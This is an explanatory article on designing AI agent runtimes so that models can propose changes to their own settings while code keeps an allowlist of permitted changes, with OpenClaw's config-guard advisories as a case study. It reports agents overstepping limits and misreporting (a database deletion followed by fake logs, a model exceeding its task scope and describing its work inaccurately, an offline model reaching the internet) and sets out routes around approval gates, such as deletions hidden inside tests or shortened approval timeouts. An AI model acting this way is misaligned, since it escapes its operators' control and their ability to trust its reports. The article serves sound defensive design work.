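# Bounded self-adjustment in AI agent runtimes: letting a model propose changes while code decides which changes exist

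## What bounded self-adjustment is and why agents change their own settings

Bounded self-adjustment is a way of building AI agents that can change how they run, but only in ways their designers have fixed beforehand. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Some agents also adjust themselves as they work, for example by switching to a cheaper model, raising their step limit or revising their own instructions. In the bounded form, the model can propose such a change, but ordinary program code holds the list of possible changes, and nothing the model writes can add to it.

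### One turn of an agent

A language model on its own produces only text. The program around it, called the agent runtime or harness, turns that text into actions in the world. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the non-model infrastructure that connects a model to the world while the model is in use. It includes permission systems, sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), output filters and execution records.

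When a coding agent has a failing test to fix, the runtime assembles a context from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's request and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model replies with text that gives a tool's name and arguments in an agreed format, such as a call to run the test suite. Code in the runtime parses the reply, checks that the tool exists and that the agent may use it, and runs the tool. It then appends the output to the context and calls the model again. The log format that Ng and colleagues propose records this exchange as a tool-call event and a tool-result event, alongside file writes, commits and human approvals.

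The model never accesses the disk or the network directly. It acts only through code written in advance, which reads stored values, called settings, at nearly every step. These settings determine which model to call, how many turns to allow, how long a command may run, and which tools need a person's approval. With self-adjustment, the model can also request changes to the runtime's own settings.

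### What an agent can change about itself

A self-changing agent has four things it could alter:

- its weights, the numbers inside the model that training produced;
- the program code of its runtime;
- its standing instructions, the text that the runtime puts before the model on every turn, including any notes the agent keeps for itself;
- its settings.

Bounded self-adjustment applies to both instructions and settings, but code can restrict settings much more tightly. A turn limit has a type and a range, so a few lines of code can fully check a new value, such as by requiring a whole number from 10 to 60. Code can check an instruction's length or require it to come from a prepared set, but because instructions are prose, it cannot predict how a model will interpret a new one.

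The extreme case is an agent that can change its own program code. If it can edit its whole runtime, it can also edit the check that was supposed to stop it, so open-ended self-rewriting agents have to manage this risk in other ways. A list of permitted changes limits an agent only while the agent cannot change the list or the code that reads it.

### Why an agent would adjust anything

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Many runtimes handle long tasks by compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a summary once the context reaches some fraction of the window. Suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compaction starts at 90 percent, or 180,000. That threshold works for an agent that answers short emails. But an agent that reads server logs may be at 175,000 tokens when it requests a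 log and gets 30,000 back. The next call needs 205,000 tokens and fails. If compaction started at 80 percent, or 160,000 tokens, the same log arriving just below the threshold would bring the total to just under 190,000, which fits.

The failures are all in the agent's own record, so the agent is well placed to find the cause. A person could make the same change, but would have to notice the pattern first. The right value also depends on the work. The drawback of earlier compaction is that it discards detail sooner.

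In bounded self-adjustment, an action is a named change that the runtime's code can carry out. For example, "compact earlier" lowers the compaction threshold by five points, but never below 60 percent. The model writes a proposal that names the action, but the proposal has no effect by itself. A gate, which is code the agent cannot change, checks the name against an allowlist and either carries out the change or refuses it. If the model proposes to switch off approval for shell commands, the gate refuses because that action isn't on the list, a behavior engineers call failing closed.

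A simple rule that lowers the threshold after the third overflow would handle this fault nearly as well as a model. The model becomes useful when the diagnosis takes some reading, for example to tell whether one unusual file caused the overflows or whether the agent searches its logs wastefully.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a bound

In a simpler design, the developer gives the agent write access to its configuration file and tells it, in the standing instructions, to change only the compaction threshold. This will usually work, but the model receives the instruction as text among other text, and training makes it likely to obey but doesn't guarantee it.

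Prompt injection makes matters worse because an attacker can hide instructions in what looks like ordinary input, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a file. The model may act on them because it reads them in the same stream as its real instructions.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote guidance for companies that already run agents. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* quotes their warning that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden." They recommend putting the control at the tool call, where a policy engine examines each request and refuses any that no rule permits. This is practitioners' advice, and Amazon sells security products, but the reasoning does not depend on their authority, because a check outside the model applies the same rules whether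 or not somebody has fooled the model.

The failure can also happen without an attacker. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything, and then created 4,000 fake users and false logs. However the freeze was imposed, no code stopped the agent from running the delete command.

More capable models still have this problem. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had meant to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the scope of its authorised tasks without checking back, and did not always accurately describe what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes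 used external tools when this was unsafe. It also reports that the model was less "lazy" on hard tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Neither report gives a failure rate, so it is hard to judge how large the problem was. But a designer who relies on a written instruction to limit self-adjustment needs the model to stay within its authorised scope, which this model tended not to do in those tests.

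Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, nearly two months after the cancellation. The claims it relays about the new model mostly concern professional work and cost, so it is unclear how much of the scope problem remains.

Mint also reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access. The pause followed an incident on 20 September in which a different model, which was supposed to work offline, reportedly reached a public chatbot through a weakness in DNS, the internet's system for looking up addresses. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's remedy was to remove a connection, which is a bound that code and networks can enforce.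 The incident also shows that such bounds can have gaps, as the offline environment did.

### The case for enforcement in the runtime

Ng and colleagues generalize this, arguing that the runtime should enforce agent safety as a contract, instead of relying on developers to have trained it into the model. The contract has a preventive half, which blocks dangerous actions, and an evidential half, which counts a task as finished only when the record contains proof that a program can check.

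The argument for the preventive half is that training produces tendencies that can fail silently on inputs nobody foresaw, because it optimises a statistical stand-in for human preferences on a finite set of examples. A rule that a person must approve every shell command can also fail, and people can game it, but the violation is visible and someone can fix the rule within hours. An allowlist of tools works the same way on strange inputs as on familiar ones.

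As evidence, the researchers collected 52 publicly reported incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 and judged whether a layered runtime could have prevented each one. They coded 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. They attributed the remaining incident, which involved Meta's Diplomacy-playing system CICERO, mainly to the system's internal goals. These figures deserve some caution because the researchers did the coding themselves, with hindsight, and the safeguards were hypothetical, so they had no chance to fail. The researchers present the survey as a sign of a recurring pattern, not as causal proof for each case. It also covers many kinds of AI failure, beginning with Microsoft's Tay chatbot, so it supports enforcement in code generally but offers little evidence about changes to settings.

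The evidential half may matter more to self-adjustment than it first appears. Ng and colleagues call evidence hard when a fixed procedure can accept or reject it without trusting the model, and soft when it depends on what the model wrote. If an agent lowers its compaction threshold and reports that things are going better, its report is soft evidence, while a count of overflow errors before and after the change is hard evidence. In their audit of 12 public agent systems, 11 captured tool outputs, but only two had anything like a gate that held back a submission until the evidence was there, and one of those two was a benchmark, not a product.

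The worked example also shows that the names on an allowlist are a poor guide to an agent's authority, meaning what it can actually affect. A coding agent may read files, write files, search text and run the test suite without asking, but it needs a person's approval to use the commands for deleting files, publishing code and fetching web addresses. Because the agent can write a test file and run it, it can put a deletion inside the test and avoid both the delete command and the approval. In this design, the sandbox around everything limits the damage, since it has no network access and reaches only the project's files.

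Ng and colleagues concede that the contract constrains actions and submissions but not goals. Readers may also doubt their stronger claim, that no improvement in models could close the gap. Bounded self-adjustment needs only the weaker premise that a model's good behaviour should not be the only thing protecting the settings that limit the model.

### Two older roots

Programs that tune themselves are much older than language models. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage, and proposed autonomic computing, in which systems run themselves according to goals an administrator sets. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) gave the standard description. Large database and server products had hundreds of adjustable parameters, few people knew how to set them, and tuning one subsystem could disrupt the whole system.

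Their remedy pairs each managed element, such as a database, with an autonomic manager that runs a loop around a shared store of knowledge. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it. The compaction example fits this loop closely. The runtime records the overflows, the model analyses them and plans a response, and the runtime executes it. The bound adds a limit on which planned changes the runtime can execute, because the planner is now a system that strangers can talk to.

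Kephart and Chess foresaw a version of that danger. They wrote that an attacker who manipulated a system's high-level policies would gain far more leverage than in an ordinary system, and that defenders might need a new branch of security to prevent the "fraudulent persuasion" of its parts, but they reported no experiments. They also expected broad objectives, which systems would interpret for themselves, to gradually replace fixed behaviours. Bounded self-adjustment deliberately stays closer to fixed behaviours.

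The idea of this boundary comes from computer security. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Two of them matter most here.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should base access on permission rather than exclusion, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If a designer forgets an entry on an allowlist, the system refuses something legitimate, and somebody soon complains. A denylist permits everything it doesn't name, so a forgotten entry lets something harmful through, perhaps without anyone noticing. Runtimes gain new settings with every release, so designers will certainly forget some entries.

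Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For a self-adjusting agent, this means every change to its settings has to go through the code that checks proposals. If the settings are in a file that the agent's ordinary file editor can overwrite, the agent can bypass that check.

Saltzer and Schroeder also saw why permissions that programs can change are harder to reason about than fixed ones. In their example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could get at a certain file means checking whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether O'Hara can change who may make that change, and so on. The same questions apply to an agent that adjusts its own settings, and the answers depend first on which settings its designer lets it change.

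## Choosing which settings the agent may change

To choose which settings the agent may change, a designer lists every setting the runtime reads and asks four questions about each. Most settings fail at least one, so the allowlist is usually short.

### Listing every setting

The inventory of settings should come from the program's code, because documentation falls behind. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through chat services such as Telegram and Slack. It is a useful case because its developers have revised its rules on self-adjustment several times. Its *Configuration reference* says that the code takes precedence over the page, and gives a command that prints the live schema, the machine-readable description of every setting the program accepts. The schema includes settings added by plugins and chat channels, which a designer who looked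 only at the core program would miss.

The configuration file may also omit settings that are in force, because every field in OpenClaw's file is optional and the program fills in defaults for any left out.

The same setting can also exist in several places. Many runtimes let one agent's value override a global one, so a turn limit might appear once for all agents and again for each agent. Some settings also have two names. An unofficial copy of source code from OpenClaw (2026), dated 18 April, looks up each command-execution setting under one name, then under another if it finds nothing. The inventory needs an entry for every name and every location.

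### Four questions for each setting

1. Does it change the agent's performance or its authority?
2. Can the designer enumerate its values?
3. Can someone undo the change and its effects?
4. Does it touch the gate, the allowlist, the logs or the evaluator (whatever judges whether a change helped)?

A performance setting changes how well, how fast or how cheaply the agent does what it may already do, while an authority setting changes what the agent can affect. To tell them apart, the designer can check whether the setting's most permissive value would let the agent reach a file, network address, credential or person it couldn't reach before, or skip an approval it used to need.

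A setting's name doesn't always show whether the agent can safely change it. Switching between two models from the same company mostly affects performance, but switching to another company's model sends the user's data somewhere new. A retry count is harmless when it applies to failed model calls, but the agent may pay twice if it applies to failed payments. When a setting affects both performance and authority, the designer can sometimes still let the agent change it by limiting the available values, for example to models from one approved provider. Otherwise it counts as an authority setting, and a person should decide.

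Enumerating the values means writing them all down or giving a rule that generates them, such as whole numbers from 0 to 3. A program can then check or test each value before the agent uses it. Some settings look open-ended only because the runtime stores them as text. If an operator approves three models, for example, the model-name setting has only three values. Listing the allowed values rarely works for web addresses and file paths.

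A runtime can easily restore a setting's old value, but the effects of the change may remain. If an agent lowers its compaction threshold and the runtime summarises a conversation early, raising the threshold again doesn't bring the lost detail back into context. Other changes remove the means of undoing them. According to OpenClaw's guide to its setup agent, a built-in assistant for configuration, the assistant can help a user choose a new network address or password for the gateway, the long-running program behind the agent. It saves these settings without applying them, because applying them might disconnect the conversation in which the user is making the change. The assistant also can't make certain repairs, because they could rewrite its own connection to the model.

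### Why the controls are off limits

A setting that touches the gate, the allowlist, the logs or the evaluator never goes on the list, however harmless it looks.

Suppose an allowlist holds five harmless settings and the allowlist itself. The agent can then change any setting in the runtime with two proposals, one to add the setting to the list and one to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder's chain of questions about who can change permissions has no natural end in such a system. If the agent can change neither the gate nor the list, the chain ends at its first step, at least for the agent.

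Logging settings can look like performance settings, since writing less saves time and disk space. But an agent that can reduce logging can remove from the log the measurements that would show that a change had failed, such as overflow counts, perhaps without intending to hide anything. It may also remove the record that someone needs to restore the old configuration.

The evaluator is the set of tests or scores that determines whether a change stays. If an agent is trying to pass more tests and can change the pass mark, it can succeed by improving its work or by lowering the mark, which is easier. Every later adjustment would then look like an improvement.

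This exclusion must also cover settings that affect approval indirectly. The address that receives approval requests isn't part of the gate's code, but whoever controls it decides who answers them. If the runtime treats silence as consent, the time limit on approvals must be excluded too, because an agent could shorten it so that requests are approved before anyone has time to answer.

### How OpenClaw's denylist fell behind

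In April 2026, an OpenClaw agent could edit its own configuration through a tool called gateway. One action replaced the whole configuration, and another merged in a partial change. Only an owner could use the tool, but the language model may act on text from other people, so OpenClaw's security model doesn't treat it as trusted. A guard in the code was supposed to stop the language model from changing the operator's settings.

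The guard used a denylist that the developers maintained by hand. In the copy of 18 April, OpenClaw's list had six entries, all about running commands, such as whether the agent had to ask first and which programs counted as safe. The guard compared the configuration before and after a proposed edit, and refused the edit if any of the six had changed. It allowed all other edits unless they newly enabled an option on a separate list of dangerous ones, which OpenClaw's security audit also used.

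Running commands is the most obvious danger in an agent like this, so it was a sensible place to begin. But OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026), an advisory of 25 April in a public database of open-source software flaws, lists several groups of operator settings that the guard didn't cover. These included:

- the rules of the sandbox;
- which plugins could run;
- the gateway's authentication and encryption;
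- connections to outside tool servers;
- protections for files and for internal network addresses.

A prompt-injected model could have made lasting changes to any of them. All are authority settings by the test above.

The first fix, in version 2026.4.20, added the missing groups to the denylist and extended the guard to per-agent overrides and to edits of single entries inside a list of values. The guard still permitted changes to any setting the denylist didn't name.

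That design lasted until version 2026.4.23. The second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), published on 5 May, explains that the schema had outgrown the denylist. The model could still change settings that affected network proxies, credential forwarding, memory and indexing, and the operator's policies. It could also change settings that affected command execution, even though all six original entries had concerned it. This mistake is common enough to have its own class in the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and OSV's *CVE-2026-45006* (2026) assigns the flaw to that class.

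This time the developers replaced the denylist with an allowlist. An agent could now edit only a narrow set of prompt and model settings, plus mention gating, which controls whether the agent answers every message in a group chat or only those that mention it. The code rejected any other edit before it reached the gateway. Miggo, a security company, notes in its analysis of the fix, *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, that this protected future settings by default.

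Even this short list had debatable entries. Mention gating has few values and is easy to reverse, but turning it off lets more strangers' messages reach the model. Prompt settings are debatable because they have no fixed list of values.

The two severity scores, 6.0 on version 4.0 of the CVSS scale and 8.8 on version 3.1, exaggerate the difference between the flaws because the versions differ. GitLab's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) scores the first flaw at 7.1 on version 3.1. The second flaw still scores higher because its assessors expected serious harm to confidentiality and availability, while the first mainly threatened the integrity of the configuration. Neither advisory mentions an actual attack.

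OpenClaw has since changed the design again. According to its *Tool and agent permissions*, the gateway tool now has "no config-write action", though other programs can still edit the configuration through the gateway's programming interface. To change the configuration, an agent sends a request to the setup agent, which turns it into one of a fixed set of operations.

This route can change far more settings than the allowlist in version 2026.4.23 permitted. According to an earlier edition of its setup guide, OpenClaw let the setup agent change any setting that a user could, except those on a short denylist covering credentials, environment variables, model providers and a few other things. This was a return to a denylist, but changes from a regular agent also needed approval in the operator's own interface.

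The current edition of the guide doesn't name that denylist but says that restrictions on operations still apply. Approval now depends on how much access the agent's run has. Restricted runs need a person's approval by default, but a run with what OpenClaw calls Full Access applies permitted changes automatically unless the operator has required approval. The operator can also grant an agent standing permission to make changes. Full Access or standing permission can authorise a change that lets code run on the host machine, even when the agent's own command-running tools are switched off.

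The agent can't widen its standing permission by itself. The operator must do it, or a person must approve the exact change. OpenClaw kept this rule when it loosened the limits on which settings the agent may change. It probably loosened them for convenience, since people want to tell an assistant to connect Slack or install a plugin, and the narrow allowlist blocked such requests. But for a run with Full Access and no approval step, the limit on self-adjustment is now much weaker than it was after the second fix. OpenClaw advises denying the gateway tool and three others to any agent that handles untrusted content.

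### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose a new release adds 10 settings to a runtime, one of them sensitive, and nobody updates the list that controls which settings the agent may change. If it is a denylist, the agent can change all 10, including the sensitive one, until someone notices. An allowlist would block all 10, so the agent couldn't change the nine harmless ones until someone asked for them to be added.

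The allowlist wrongly withholds nine settings and the denylist wrongly exposes only one, so the choice depends on how much harm each mistake does. A withheld setting leaves the agent on a default that may be slow or expensive. A user complains, and a reviewer spends perhaps 15 minutes deciding whether to add the setting to the allowlist. If users ask for all nine, the reviews take about two and a quarter hours. The harm from an exposed setting depends on what it controls, but if it controls credentials or the sandbox, one bad change could easily do more harm than withholding all nine. The mistake may also go unnoticed, as Saltzer and Schroeder warned.

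The gap grows with time if nobody updates either list. After a year of monthly releases like this one, the denylist would expose 12 sensitive settings and the allowlist would withhold 108 harmless ones. Reviewing those 108 would take 27 hours, although most agents would never need more than a handful of them.

A maintained denylist does better, but perhaps not by enough. If the reviewer catches nine sensitive settings out of ten, the chance of missing at least one of the year's 12 is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72 percent. The same reviewer would make mistakes with an allowlist too, but only about settings that somebody asks to add. If users ask for 10 of the 120 new settings and one of those is sensitive, the chance of wrongly admitting it is 10 percent.

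These numbers are invented, and a different share of sensitive settings would change them. The argument also depends on nobody reviewing the agent's changes one by one. If a person reads and approves each change, a forgotten denylist entry does less damage, which may be why OpenClaw accepted a denylist in its earlier setup agent. But people who approve many routine requests tend to stop reading them.

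An allowlist should name individual settings. Settings usually form a tree, in which a branch called "model" might hold the model's name, temperature and token limit. If the allowlist names the whole branch, the agent can also change any setting that a later release adds there, just as it could with a denylist.

The code must also interpret an empty list to mean that the agent may change nothing. OSV's *CVE-2026-35649* describes an earlier OpenClaw flaw in which the program treated a deliberately empty allowlist as if nobody had set one, and so restored revoked permissions. That allowlist controlled access, but the same error would be just as damaging in a list of settings the agent may change.

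### Fixing authority in the agent's definition

Some systems avoid much of this sorting by keeping authority settings where nothing that happens during a run can change them. For example, *Agent Configuration* for Conductor, an open-source engine for running workflows and agents, separates definition settings from run settings. Definition settings become part of the agent when a developer deploys it, while the caller (whoever starts the agent on a task) supplies run settings for each run.

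The agent's definition contains all of what Conductor calls capability settings. These settings determine whether the agent can run commands and which ones, whether it can execute code and in which languages, and which secrets it receives. According to the guide, "a caller must not be able to widen them at run time." The definition also fixes the agent's tools and its guardrails, which are checks on its input and output. A developer has to redeploy the agent to change any of these.

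For a single run, a caller can choose a different model and set its temperature (how random its answers are), output length limit and reasoning effort. These choices don't change the deployed agent, so a bad one lasts only for that run.

Conductor's rule was written for callers, but the reasoning also applies to a self-adjusting agent, because it too requests changes while running, possibly under the influence of text that a stranger wrote. If the runtime accepts proposals only for run settings, no proposal can add a tool or a command. An auditor can then determine most of the agent's maximum authority from its definition, without tracing every adjustment.

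Conductor's version has two gaps. A caller can supply credentials for a run in addition to those in the definition, which widens what the agent can reach despite the general rule. A model's name in Conductor includes its provider, so overriding the model may change which company receives the data. A designer who borrows this scheme for self-adjustment should keep credentials out of the agent's proposals and limit the choice of models to approved names.

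NVIDIA's *Understand Runtime Changes* makes a related distinction for NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. It separates what the initial setup writes into the sandbox image, what the running sandbox can reload, and what needs a rebuild. Even switching to another model from the same provider requires lowering a protection called shields, making the change, and raising the shields again. This is stricter than Conductor and would prevent an agent from switching to a cheaper model halfway through a task.

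Both designs make legitimate changes slower. An agent that needs a new command to finish its work has to stop and wait for a person, and for authority settings the designs are meant to impose that delay.

### Settings that hold free text

Prompts are the hardest settings to classify. An allowlist can restrict the agent to editing only its standing instructions, but nobody can list everything the agent might write there. A 100-character instruction that uses only lower-case letters and spaces has 27^100 possible values, or about 10^143. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

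A new prompt can change how an agent uses the authority it already has, but it can't grant more. If the sandbox has no network connection, the agent can't create one by writing in its prompt that it may use the internet. But if the agent can already send email or delete files, a new prompt may still have serious consequences.

The change also lasts. An injected instruction on a web page normally affects one conversation. If the model copies it into the standing instructions, the runtime will include it at the start of every later conversation, where the operator's own words go.

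The safest option is to replace the free text with a fixed list of options. A developer could write brief, standard and thorough versions of the instructions, test each one, and let the agent pick among them. A template with blanks is more flexible. For example, "Write comments in" followed by one of eight languages gives eight possible instructions, and a person can read them all beforehand.

Both options prevent the agent from recording anything the developer didn't foresee, even when it would be useful. For example, a coding agent that finds the tests fail unless a certain database is running would save time on later tasks by writing this down. One compromise is to have a person approve each new note. Another is to have notes expire at the end of the project, which limits the harm a bad one can do. A length limit makes notes easier to review, but even a short note can be dangerous.

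A designer who allows free text in a setting should assume that it will eventually contain the worst sentence an attacker could write. If the agent's fixed authority would keep the damage acceptable even then, the agent can be allowed to change that setting.

### Five settings for a coding agent

Suppose the designer of a coding agent has worked through the inventory and decided to let the agent change five settings:

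| Setting | What it controls | Permitted values | Number of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Which of three approved models the runtime calls | Small, medium, large | 3 |
| Reasoning effort | How much the model works through a problem before answering | Low, medium, high, maximum | 4 |
| Turn limit | How many turns the agent may take on a task | 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 5 |
| Compaction threshold | How full the context window gets before the runtime summarises it | 60, 70, 80, 90 percent | 4 |
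| Retries | How many times the runtime repeats a failed model call | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 |

The values are deliberately coarse. The turn limit doubles at each step because the difference between 40 and 41 turns hardly matters, and doubling covers a wide range in five steps. The compaction threshold moves in steps of ten points for the same reason. The five settings allow 960 combinations, few enough for a program to check every one.

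Each setting counts as a performance setting only because of how the designer defined it. The three models come from one provider that the operator already uses, so switching between them sends no data to a new company. The runtime retries only model calls, never tool calls, so it can't repeat a command that has already deleted or published something. Only the compaction threshold may permanently affect a running task, so the runtime keeps the full conversation on disk, where the agent can look up details that the summary left out.

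The turn limit is more contentious. Conductor puts it in the agent's definition, with a default of 25, and describes it as the main protection against an agent that loops endlessly. In this example the agent can raise its own limit, but only up to a maximum of 160, which is fixed in code.

Spending is still a problem, because it is part of the agent's authority and several of these settings can increase it. With a limit of 10 turns and no retries, a task makes at most 10 calls to the model. With 160 turns and three retries per call, it could make 640, each possibly to the largest model at maximum effort. No single setting looks expensive enough to exclude, so the designer adds a spending cap for each task. The runtime stops the task when it reaches the cap, and the agent can't change the cap.

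## Turning the model's text into a permitted action

The coding agent's five settings allow 960 combinations, but a model doesn't output a combination. It outputs text, and code has to turn that text into one permitted change or into no change at all. The designer can leave more or less of the choice to the model:

1. With a rule, code picks the action from measurements and only logs the model's text.
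2. With a menu, the model names an action and code looks the name up in a table.
3. With a form, the model also fills in values, and code checks their type and range.
4. With a draft, the model writes the change itself, and a gate admits or refuses it.

One runtime can mix these, for example by using a rule for retries and a draft for anything that needs new software.

### Letting a rule choose

With a rule, the designer decides in advance which measurements lead to which action. The runtime then applies the rule at fixed times, such as after every 20 tasks. For the five settings it might look like this:

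```
function choose(counts):
    if counts.spending_cap_hits  >= 2: return "smaller_model"
    if counts.context_overflows  >= 3: return "compact_earlier"
    if counts.turn_limit_hits    >= 3: return "more_turns"
    if counts.failed_model_calls >= 5: return "more_retries"
    if counts.failed_test_runs   >= 5: return "more_effort"
    return nothing

function review(counts, model_text):
    log(model_text)
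    action = choose(counts)
    if action is not nothing:
        apply(action)
```

Each action moves one setting one place along its list of permitted values, and does nothing if the setting is already at the end.

A rule works for faults that can be counted clearly, such as overflows and failed calls, but it does badly when the count doesn't reveal the cause, as when a single enormous file produces all three overflows. A developer can use the logged text to compare the model's suggestions with the rule's choices for a few weeks. If the model's diagnoses are usually better, that is a reason to give it a menu.

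### Noninterference

The rule has a property called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) to make claims about secrecy precise. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second can see. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, says it proved useful for military systems that hold information at several levels of secrecy. On such a system, a user without clearance should see the same screen whatever a cleared user is doing.

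For self-adjustment, the input that must have no effect is the model's text, and the output to protect is the chosen action. If f(c, t) is the action that the code chooses from counts c and text t, noninterference requires

f(c, t) = f(c, t′) for all counts c and all texts t and t′.

`choose` satisfies this because it never receives the text. An auditor still has to read everything `choose` calls, in case any of it gets the text another way, such as from the log.

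A replay test can catch such mistakes. The tester takes the stored counts from 200 past reviews and runs each set three times: with the original text, with no text, and with a paragraph-long demand for the largest model. All three runs must choose the same action. Detecting a violation takes more than one run because noninterference is defined by comparing runs. A model that chose the action after reading both the counts and the text would probably fail this test eventually.

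### How the text regains some influence

The guarantee covers a single decision. Over a longer period, the text affects the counts through the agent's actions. Suppose an attacker's web page gets the agent to open three huge files. The context overflows three times, so the rule lowers the compaction threshold at the next review. The attacker has changed a setting even though the page's text was never an input to the rule.

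The first defence is to have the runtime record the signals itself. It can take the token count from the model provider's response and the exit code from the operating system. If it counted how often the model wrote "context overflow", an attacker could change the count with a sentence, and the formula above would not hold in practice.

Accurate recording isn't always enough. In the code above, `failed_test_runs` comes from the runtime, but a coding agent can edit the tests, so the runtime could accurately record the failure of a test that the agent had rewritten to fail. Tests that the agent can't edit would provide a better signal. Ng and colleagues' distinction between hard and soft evidence doesn't resolve this problem, because a fixed procedure can verify that a test failed without showing who made it fail.

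Some influence remains even with good signals. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes how untrusted text spreads through an agent's intermediate reasoning and through reuse in later steps or sessions, often after the agent has paraphrased it. A designer could remove all such influence only by stopping the agent from reacting to what it reads, which would make it useless. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests from anyone. The assistant violates strict noninterference just by doing its job, because its answers tell strangers when the user is free. Another security design, *PACE* (2026), therefore uses noninterference as a standard for comparison and doesn't claim to achieve it.

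Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and controls but never obeys untrusted content. The agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. A similar comparison works for the rule. An attacker who controls everything the agent reads can trigger only the five actions in `choose`, and only by causing real overflows or failures. If the designer can tolerate every one of those actions at a bad moment, the attacker's remaining influence is tolerable too.

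### Letting the model pick from a menu

The designer writes every action on the menu, but the model uses its reading of the situation to decide which one fits and when to request it.

```
MENU = {
    "smaller_model":   (model_size, -1),
    "larger_model":    (model_size, +1),
    "less_effort":     (reasoning_effort, -1),
    "more_effort":     (reasoning_effort, +1),
    "fewer_turns":     (turn_limit, -1),
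    "more_turns":      (turn_limit, +1),
    "compact_earlier": (compaction_threshold, -1),
    "compact_later":   (compaction_threshold, +1),
    "fewer_retries":   (retries, -1),
    "more_retries":    (retries, +1)
}

function handle(reply):
    log(reply)
    name = parse(reply)      # contents of the "adjustment" field, or nothing
    if name is nothing:
        return
    if name is not in MENU:
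        log("refused", name)
        return
    setting, step = MENU[name]
    move(setting, step)
```

Suppose the agent repeatedly has to wait for a person to approve its shell commands. It writes a reply that explains the delay and puts `disable_shell_approval` in the adjustment field. The runtime logs the reply, and `parse` extracts the name. The lookup finds no such entry, so the code logs a refusal and returns. The explanation doesn't affect the lookup, and no setting changes. The runtime may send the model a fixed message saying that the action doesn't exist, which avoids copying the model's own text back into the context.

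Developers can easily undermine this lookup by making it more forgiving. If it accepts the closest match, a request for `unlimited_turns` may turn into `more_turns`, and the agent makes a change that nobody asked for. If a second model interprets unclear requests, an attacker has another model to fool. Even an ordinary lookup can match names the developer never added. In JavaScript, a plain object used as a table returns a value for `constructor` because it inherits a property with that name. Using a `Map` avoids this problem.

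The parser should also read the name from a dedicated field. If it searched the whole reply for phrases such as "compact earlier", it would act even when the model was quoting a web page containing them.

With this menu, a reply of any length can only trigger one of ten actions or do nothing. An attacker who fully controls the model can choose among these 11 outcomes and combine them over several replies. A menu therefore suits cases where the diagnosis takes judgement and the designer can accept the worst choice on the list.

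### The action-selector pattern

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version of the menu, called the action-selector pattern. The model translates a user's request into one or more predefined actions, like an "LLM-modulated 'switch' statement". A customer service bot built this way might fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the password page. The model never sees what these actions return, so text planted in the company's data can't influence its choice.

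The pattern makes an agent less flexible. For an assistant that organises files, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues judge it trivially immune to injection, but note that it loses most of the model's ability to search by meaning and shifts most of the work to writing the commands. For the customer service bot, a list of acceptable requests blocks legitimate ones that its developers didn't think of.

A self-adjustment menu is usually vulnerable to prompt injection, unlike the action selector it resembles. The agent requests changes because of what has happened during the task, so it has already read logs, files and web pages. An instruction injected into any of them can influence which change it requests.

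The runtime could recover the immunity by having the model pick its size, reasoning effort and turn limit from the user's request alone, before it opens anything, and then withdrawing the menu for the rest of the task. Dongol proves a related result about data leaks. If the runtime withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time of the first untrusted read, and never restores them, injected calls can't leak anything beyond what the reference agent would. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection makes only one call and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. It doesn't cover settings, but timing matters for them too, because if the runtime withdraws the menu only after the model reads the first web page, an injection in that page can use the menu first.

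Choosing early doesn't help with faults that appear halfway through a task. For those, the designer can use another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' patterns, map-reduce, in which a separate model without tools reads each untrusted document and returns only a limited answer. In their example, each model classifies one file as an invoice or not, so a malicious file can at worst cause its own misclassification. Similarly, an isolated model could read the log of each failed task and return one of four causes, such as "one unusual file" or "wasteful searching". Ordinary code would count the answers and apply a rule to adjust the settings. A malicious log would then add one false answer out of perhaps 20.

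### Separating the plan from the data in CaMeL

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, applies this kind of separation to entire tasks. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it builds on his earlier dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model sees the user's request but never the untrusted data, and a quarantined model with no tools reads that data.

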